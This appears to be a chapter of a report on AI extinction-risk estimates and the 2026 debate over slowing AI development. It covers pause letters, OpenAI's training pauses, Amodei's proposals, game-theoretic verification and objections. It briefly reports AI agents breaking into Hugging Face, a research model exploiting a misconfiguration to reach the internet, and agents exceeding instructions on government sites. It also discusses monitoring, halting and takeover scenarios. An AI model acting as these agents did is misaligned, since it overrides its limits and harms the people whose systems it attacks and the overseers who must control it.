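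Hinton has given several estimates. *The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025) quotes him as saying that he would tell governments there was a 10% chance of AI wiping out humanity within 20 years, and in April 2024 as putting the existential threat at more than 50%. According to Semafor, he told the BBC in September 2026 that a 10% risk of extinction "seems a not unreasonable estimate". The definitions vary, and a scientist may also give governments a more cautious number than his own to allow for colleagues who disagree. Hinton told CNN that anybody who estimates such probabilities is "really just making a wild guess".

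Christiano's estimates rose within ten weeks. His September figures come from *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (Christiano, 2026). In November, speaking as a private citizen, he told the podcast host Patel that the danger of an AI takeover within a year was "more like a 10% risk than a 1% risk" (Patel, 2026, *Paul Christiano*). Headlines reported this as about 10%, but his statement, taken literally, was looser. Measured by ratio, any figure above about 3.2% is closer to 10% than to 1%, including his September figure of 4%.

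But his view probably did change. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*, reports that he pointed to new evidence, including hundreds of mathematical results that AI systems had produced in about a month. Wells (2026), in *Driverless*, describes a lecture in Toronto in which Christiano called a takeover within three years "something like a coin flip" if companies develop AI as fast as possible. He defined a takeover as AI systems being in charge and people having no more hope of stopping them than an ordinary person has of stopping the US military. Wilkins (2026), in *OpenAI Board Member Warns Public They Could Be "Dead or Enslaved"*, quotes him as putting the chance of a broader harm within a year at "maybe 20 percent", in which misaligned AI kills or enslaves people or disrupts normal life through collateral damage.

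Christiano's November estimates include roughly 10%, 20% and 50%. These are consistent because the 20% covers more kinds of harm than the 10%, while the 50% covers three years and assumes that nobody slows down. A newspaper could truthfully report any of them as his estimate of the risk from AI.

The sceptics give fewer numbers, partly because many of them object to estimating the risk at all. Field describes LeCun's estimate as effectively zero, but LeCun says any estimate is a wild guess. He bases his position on his view that engineers will build AI to pursue only the goals people give it. The risk is tiny if he is right about that, but his low estimate has little other support. Justifying Yampolskiy's estimate of 99.99% would require near certainty about every step in a long argument, including steps about technology that doesn't exist yet.

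### What a number without a track record means

Estimates of the chance of human extinction can't be checked the way weather forecasts can. When a forecaster gives a 10% chance of rain, people can check whether it rains on about one in ten such days. Extinction can happen only once, and nobody would be left to compare the estimates with the outcome.

A year without catastrophe is also very weak evidence against a small yearly risk. Suppose someone trusts two forecasters equally, one who puts the yearly risk at 4% and one who puts it at 0.1%. Both expect a safe year, so after one, trust in the first forecaster should fall only from 50% to 49%. After ten safe years, it should still be about 40%. People who warn of catastrophe will therefore look wrong for a long time even if they are right.

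These estimates are statements of belief. Christiano calls his numbers a way to communicate roughly how big he thinks the problem is, and does not claim to have a model that produces precise or stable estimates. Even a rough number is more useful than a word such as "serious", because it lets two people discover that they disagree by a factor of ten. It can also help with decisions that depend only on the rough size of the risk. As Axios points out, a 10% estimate inside an AI company can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty, but almost nobody would board a plane with a 10% chance of crashing. Almost nobody would board at 1% either, so a passenger could decide without knowing which figure was right.

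The comparison with planes is limited because a 10% chance of a crash would come from counting crashes, whereas the 10% for AI comes from judging arguments. An estimate based on an argument can change suddenly if someone finds a mistake in it, and adding a decimal place doesn't make it more accurate. Carlsmith's calculation at least shows which premises its result depends on, which a bare percentage doesn't.

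Agreement between estimates is also weaker evidence than it appears, because people read each other's numbers. In an extreme case, Kauk put the first version of AI Impacts' question to 241 language models. Their median answer was 10%, and 90% of them answered between 3.5% and 15.8%, a much narrower range than the researchers'. Kauk thinks the models probably echo their training data, which includes published surveys, and 18% of their explanations mentioned surveys, experts or forecasters. Someone who asks a chatbot about extinction may wrongly conclude that there is a consensus. Human experts vary more, but many of them have also read that the usual answer is between 5% and 20%.

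Forecasts of the steps leading to catastrophe are easier to test than forecasts of catastrophe itself. In November 2026 Christiano saw "maybe a 1/3 chance" of superintelligence within a year if companies did not slow down. If someone starts out trusting his forecast and a sceptic's forecast of 1% equally, and the year passes with no slowdown and no superintelligence, their trust in Christiano's forecast should fall from 50% to about 40%. If he had instead forecast a 4% annual risk of catastrophe, it would take ten years of survival to reduce their trust by as much.

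## The call to slow development and the objections to it

Nobody has a reliable figure for the chance of catastrophe, but companies and governments still have to decide how fast AI should advance. People who want to slow down argue that conclusive evidence of danger may come too late to act on. Critics think that early rules will probably be bad, that a slowdown would help less careful rivals, or that its supporters stand to profit from it. In 2026 the heads of the largest AI companies joined the call for a slowdown, and OpenAI twice stopped some of its own work.

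### Acting before proof

If a safety law takes 18 months to come into force and unmistakable evidence of danger appears only a year before a disaster, lawmakers would have to start work six months before they had that evidence. If faster AI progress cut the warning to six months, they would have to start a year before the evidence appeared. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compares political institutions to Treebeard, the wise but slow tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a whole day to greet another tree. He points out that AI models could hardly write a sensible line of code four years earlier and now do most of the programming at the leading AI companies.

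But the earlier lawmakers act, the less they know about what they are regulating. The British scholar David Collingridge described this dilemma in 1980, when he argued that a technology is easy to change only while its effects are still unclear. A law written in 2023 would probably have applied to models only once companies released them. Such a law would not have covered most of the agents that broke into Hugging Face, because they ran on a model that OpenAI never meant to release.

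Governments can partly avoid the dilemma by preparing to act without yet deciding when. They can require companies to report incidents, train inspectors and give somebody the legal power to halt a training run. These steps would do fairly little harm if the danger turned out to be imaginary. Governments would still have to decide when to use that power, and experts may disagree about that as much as they do now.

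### From a pause letter to the companies' own staff

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, published an open letter asking all AI developers to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The letter called for governments to impose a moratorium if developers refused. More than 30,000 people signed, including Bengio, Russell and Elon Musk. No major developer stopped, and Musk announced a rival AI company that July.

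In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argues that a pause made little sense then because nobody could have used the time well. The models were too weak to act as agents or to deceive anyone much, so studying their alignment would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He is probably right about alignment research, but governments could have spent six months on inspectors and reporting rules, which don't depend on having capable models.

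The Statement on AI Risk followed in May 2023 and proposed no particular policy. In September 2024, scientists from China and several Western countries met in Venice, among them Bengio and Andrew Yao, a Chinese winner of the Turing Award. They asked governments to draw up emergency plans, with national authorities that could detect and respond to AI incidents and an international body to connect them. Progress has been slow, as Australia's long wait to hear about the Medicare breach suggests, though there has been some between the two largest AI powers. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, welcomes White House steps towards a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents.

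In October 2025, the Future of Life Institute organised another statement, which called for a ban on developing superintelligence. Its signatories ranged from Hinton and Bengio to Steve Bannon, Donald Trump's former strategist. Unlike the 2023 letter, which set a minimum period, the statement called for the ban to last until there was broad scientific consensus that superintelligence could be built safely and controllably, and strong public support for building it. Scientists disagree so much about the risk that a ban on those terms could last for decades. AI companies continued development despite the statement.

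On 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach, employees of AI companies made the next call in an open letter titled "Pacing the Frontier". SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026) reported 1,134 signatories, all from companies building the most advanced models. Nolan's *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (2026) reported more than 1,200 by the next day.

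They asked the US government to help build the tools to slow AI development if that ever became necessary. They did not ask for an immediate slowdown, which made the letter easier for executives to support. Amodei signed it, and OpenAI endorsed the idea that the world might need to pace AI "at some point in the future". Some signatories' warnings were stronger than the letter's. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) quotes Leo Gao of OpenAI, who compared the coming intelligence explosion to a "runaway nuclear chain reaction".

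### Amodei's proposals

In September, days after Coxon's resignation, Amodei argued that it was time to slow down because AI had begun to speed up its own development, and because a group of agents as misaligned as those that attacked Hugging Face, but more capable, could do catastrophic damage. He thought that even an extra year or two before models reached critical abilities could greatly reduce the risk if researchers used the time to improve alignment. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, notes that Altman and Musk both responded favourably.

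Amodei's November essay outlines a possible law that would require companies to assess their models' risks, submit to outside testing and audits, and give independent evaluators the same kind of access that employees have. The government could block risky training. A company would also have to wait, perhaps for 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

The waiting period is meant to slow an intelligence explosion. Ten generations of models would take at least 600 days, so Christiano's scenario of enormous progress within six months could not happen. But a company might avoid the rule by improving its models in many small steps, none of which counted as "much stronger". The law would need a good measure of how capable a model is, and METR's work suggests that such measures are becoming less reliable.

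Anthropic has voluntarily adopted a milder version. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that the company will experiment with a 14-day wait after training each model that advances the frontier. The company also delayed the pre-training of its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to protect its weights from theft and improve its alignment. Amodei calls this "very substantial" because the leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

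Amodei still opposes a complete stop, calling it "both infeasible and undesirable". In his view, it would let authoritarian states build powerful AI first and deprive people of its benefits, and it is unnecessary because careful developers can make the risks very small. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Amodei asserts this last point without arguing for it. The dispute matters because a few extra months could help a lot if alignment mostly needs more careful work, but might not change the outcome if it needs an idea that nobody has had.

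### OpenAI's two pauses

OpenAI announced its first pause on 18 August, having stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* attributes the pause to the Hugging Face breach and early evidence that its coming Astra model might reach the company's "Critical" level of hacking ability. ABC News' *OpenAI pauses some AI training after autonomous cyberattack* (2026) quotes Altman as saying that the whole field would have to coordinate on safety standards, but OpenAI would "act unilaterally in the meantime".

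Some work had already resumed by then, with better monitoring, though OpenAI kept its largest planned run on hold. 刘 (2026), in *“急踩刹车”，OpenAI暂缓前沿模型训练两周*, reports that the new system is meant to raise an alarm within 30 minutes of suspicious activity. OpenAI estimated that monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as the activity being monitored. This is a large expense, and a company in a race would save money by skipping the monitoring.

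The second pause was broader, covering training and evaluation of the most capable models. It began after a research model exploited a misconfiguration in September and briefly gained limited internet access. The public learned of it late that month, hours after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had exceeded their instructions on US government websites. KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* quotes OpenAI's promise to resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards".

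OpenAI restarted on 1 October, after tightening security and cutting off internet access for training its most advanced models. By November it could stop a research job's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*. It also held back one finished model, GPT-6.1 Astra. Beaumont (2026) reports in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* that the model had become more persistent at completing tasks, which OpenAI had to weigh against the risk of unauthorised behaviour.

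These pauses are good evidence that a company can stop without collapsing. Within weeks of restarting, OpenAI had a model that solved Britain's hardest hacking test faster and more cheaply than its predecessor. But the pauses were short, and OpenAI alone decided when its safeguards were good enough. KSL's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access* reports that three weeks after the restart, METR and Redwood Research announced several newly discovered vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal systems.

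Outsiders also struggle to tell a safety pause from a commercial one. Commenters whom 刘 quotes suspected that "paused for safety" could become a standard excuse for a disappointing training run. OpenAI was also short of computing power in September. Siddiqui (2026), in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*, notes that it had stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT plan. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* says that developers should have to document why an advanced reinforcement learning run is safe before they continue it. Ideally, they would write a *safety case*, a structured argument from evidence like those that engineers use in aviation and nuclear power. Outsiders could check the developers' reasoning if they were able to read these documents.

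### Why companies race when both would rather slow down

The employees who signed the July letter said that "intense competitive pressure" prevents any company from slowing down alone. Game theorists call this kind of problem a *prisoner's dilemma*. Suppose two companies, A and B, each choose to slow down or race without knowing what the other will do. For each outcome, the first number is how good it is for A and the second is how good it is for B. The numbers are invented, and at first only their ranking matters.

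| | B slows down | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A slows down | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| A races | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B slows down, A gets 4 by racing and 3 by slowing down too. If B races, A gets 1 by racing and 0 by slowing down. A therefore does better by racing, whatever B does, and B can reason the same way. So they both race and get 1 each, although they could have had 3 each by slowing down together.

A promise doesn't solve the problem, because each company would gain by breaking it. Verification can. Suppose inspectors catch a company that secretly races with probability q, early enough for the other company to start racing too, so that both end up with 1. Racing against a company that slows down is then worth

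4(1 − q) + 1q = 4 − 3q

on average. This is less than 3 if q is above one-third, so even quite unreliable inspectors can remove the temptation to cheat. Each company still has to worry that the other will cheat without being caught. Slowing down is the better choice only if a company thinks the other will slow down with a probability above (1 − q)/2q.

| Chance that inspectors catch a cheat | Value of cheating on a company that slows down | How likely the other company must be to slow down |
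|---|---|---|
| 0% | 4 | No probability is high enough |
| 50% | 2.5 | More than 50% |
| 70% | 1.9 | More than 21% |
| 90% | 1.3 | More than 6% |

With good inspection, rivals hardly need to trust each other. This is the main purpose of Amodei's embedded evaluators, which he compares to the supervisors that regulators place inside some banks. But an evaluator needs access that the company cannot withdraw. METR's assessment of Anthropic lost one of its planned topics halfway through, and Anthropic decided what the public could read.

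Companies also can't simply agree to slow down, because competition law restricts deals between rivals. Amodei accepts that some useful forms of coordination are legally difficult and need government support.

#### Proposals before the US Congress

As of 4 December 2026, Congress had passed none of its three main AI proposals. According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones, without overriding stronger state laws. The revised FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards. The MONITOR Act would require approval before a company releases an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft and the only one with a Republican backer, would place government evaluators inside companies and allow limits on how fast capabilities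 grow. Most of its measures would take 18 months to start, but emergency powers to halt a model would begin almost immediately.

### Which payoffs people dispute

In the table, racing alone is the best outcome for a company, but it may not be if the winner could lose control of what it builds. Suppose racing alone is worth 4 if it goes well and −10 if it ends in catastrophe, and the probability of catastrophe is r. Its average value is then 4 − 14r, which falls below 3, the value of both companies slowing down, once r is above about 7%. A company that accepted the median AI researcher's estimate of 5% would still be tempted to race against a slower rival, while one that accepted Hinton's 10% would not. People who disagree about racing may therefore disagree about the size of the risk.

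This gives a frightened company less reason to stop than it seems to. If its rival will race anyway, stopping doesn't remove the danger, and the company may believe it would be the more careful winner. Mowshowitz accepts that Anthropic can improve its competitors' safety practices by example, but thinks it also encourages them to race towards superintelligence. He calls this a bad deal because he considers even the best current practices "woefully inadequate".

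The table may also overstate how much a company loses by slowing down alone. OpenAI and Anthropic each slowed down for several weeks and stayed among the leaders. A delay of several months would be much harder to recover from, because it could use up a company's whole lead.

#### China

The largest dispute is about what happens if American companies slow down and Chinese ones do not. Suppose the Americans are five months ahead, which is in line with AISI's estimate of how far downloadable models trail the leading ones. If they worked at half speed for a year while the Chinese companies kept their pace, they would make six months' progress and the Chinese would make twelve, so China would end the year a month ahead. A six-week delay would shorten the American lead by less than a third.

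Amodei wants to protect this lead by restricting exports of advanced chips while trying to reach an agreement with China. Mowshowitz makes a similar argument and supports three bills to tighten the controls. He thinks the United States is far enough ahead to take reasonable precautions. That seems right for delays of weeks, but whether it holds for a delay of a year would depend on how well the controls work. In December 2026 members of Congress questioned the head of Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, about the diversion of its chips to China.

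People also disagree about what China's leaders want. If they would keep racing whatever the United States did, an offer to slow down together would fail. But a government that cares so much about control has reason to fear AI that nobody can control, and Chinese scientists were among those who asked for emergency plans in 2024. The United States could test whether China is willing, at little risk, by offering to slow down only if both sides can verify that the other is doing so.

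Verification would be harder between countries than between companies. Large data centres need a lot of power and specialised chips, so inspectors could probably find most of them. They would find it much harder to know what the chips are doing. Neither government would be keen to give foreign evaluators the access that METR had at Anthropic.

Fear of China is a much better argument for racing if the main danger is a hostile government deliberately using powerful AI, because then it matters a great deal who builds it first. If the main danger is loss of control, a country gains very little by winning the race with a system it can't control. Alex Zhao, an OpenAI researcher who signed the July letter, compared the competition to the Manhattan Project, the American effort to build the first atomic bomb, and warned that fear of falling behind could lead governments to tolerate catastrophic risks.

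### Distraction from present harms

When the pause letter appeared in 2023, the AI researchers Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender and two colleagues replied that it focused on imaginary future systems. They said companies were already exploiting workers, using people's data without permission and filling the internet with synthetic media, and they wanted governments to deal with those harms.

Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi of the University of Zurich tested part of this objection in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, published in *PNAS* in 2025. In three experiments, 10,800 people read news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk, described its present harms or emphasised its benefits. The catastrophic headlines made people more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about present harms. Whichever headlines they read, people were considerably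 more worried about present harms than about catastrophe.

This is strong evidence against the idea that people who fear extinction more must fear fraud or discrimination less. The critics can reply that they were mainly talking about institutions. A legislature has limited time and a foundation has limited money, and reading a few headlines in a survey doesn't use up either. The experiments also can't measure the effects of years of news coverage.

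The two causes compete over some policies but not others. Incident reports, outside audits and legal liability help with both present and future dangers. In September 2026, consumer groups and campaigners for children's safety joined AI safety organisations in asking the US Senate for binding standards, so some people who work on present harms evidently see those organisations as allies. But a law that covers only the few most powerful models would do nothing about a cheap system that wrongly denies someone a loan.

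### Self-interest

Some critics think companies exaggerate the danger to make their products sound powerful. Karpf points out that while Amodei was asking for a slowdown, Anthropic was winning the race, preparing to sell shares and describing a potential market worth $30 trillion. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, accused Amodei of a different kind of self-interest. He called the November plan "regulatory capture", which means that companies shape the rules to suit themselves.

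Regulatory capture is a realistic worry because large companies can afford to comply with rules that small ones cannot. If compliance cost $20 million a year, it would take about 0.03% of Anthropic's revenue, which had reached an annual rate of $65 billion by July, but half the revenue of a start-up that earned $40 million a year. Lawmakers can reduce this advantage by exempting small developers. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) reports that the original FRONTIER Act set different requirements for developers of different sizes.

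The most specific evidence against Anthropic is a draft bill it circulated among lawmakers, which leaked in October. In *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, Hashim (2026) argues that the draft was weaker than the FRONTIER Act and might have made it harder to stop the release of a dangerous model. In November, by contrast, Amodei said that states should be free to go further than federal law in most areas, and that obeying the rules should not protect a company from lawsuits. Both of his positions could cost Anthropic money. He may have changed his mind or been responding to criticism of the draft. He published the essay after the shares had started trading, so it can't have been marketing for the sale, although a listed company still cares about its share price.

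Self-interest is a poor explanation for the warnings as a whole. Hinton gave up a job at Google to speak freely, and Bengio and Russell have given similar warnings from universities for years. Bengio does raise money for his own approach to safe AI, but none of the three profits from sales of Claude or ChatGPT. The sceptics have interests too, since LeCun runs an AI company and most investors would lose money in a slowdown.

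Other critics believe the warnings and accuse Anthropic of ignoring them. On 18 November 2026, as the company was going public, the Center for AI Safety published a statement calling it "not a safe AI company". The signatories complained that Anthropic warns against self-improving AI while racing to build it first. The organisers also cited Anthropic's decision in February to drop its commitments to pause unilaterally. More than 1,000 people signed within a week, including the Turing Award winner Judea Pearl. The signatories ranged from safety researchers to people who want AI to develop faster.

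This is a serious reason not to let Anthropic judge its own safety. It is weak evidence about how dangerous AI is, because a company can profit from a true warning or fail to act on it. The July letter's signatories would add that a company trapped in a race will behave inconsistently until somebody changes the rules for everyone. That explanation is convenient for Anthropic, but it is also consistent with the payoff table.

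### The cost of delay

A slowdown would also postpone whatever good AI can do. Amodei thinks AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. His father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure a few years later, so he has a personal reason to take the delay seriously.

About 60 million people die each year. If AI will eventually prevent a tenth of those deaths, a slowdown that postpones this by a year would lead to six million more deaths. Human extinction would kill about eight billion people, so by this rough calculation the slowdown would save more lives than it lost if it reduced the chance of extinction by more than 0.075 percentage points. For someone who puts the risk at 5%, that means lowering it to about 4.9%.

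The threshold is low, but a delay would not necessarily meet it. A year's delay in which nobody learned how to make AI safer would lose six million lives without reducing the risk, and one that let a more reckless developer take the lead could increase it. The calculation also counts only deaths, so its result would differ for a catastrophe that left everyone alive but powerless. Someone who puts the chance of extinction at one in a million would reject the delay, because removing that risk completely would save only 8,000 lives on average.

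The estimate of six million is probably too high for the slowdown Amodei proposes. Doctors and scientists could keep using existing models while companies took longer over the next ones, and new treatments would still need years of clinical trials. The economic cost could come sooner. Axios estimates that about 40% of the US stock market depends on expectations about AI, so even a brief slowdown could hurt people's savings, and governments would come under pressure to end it early.
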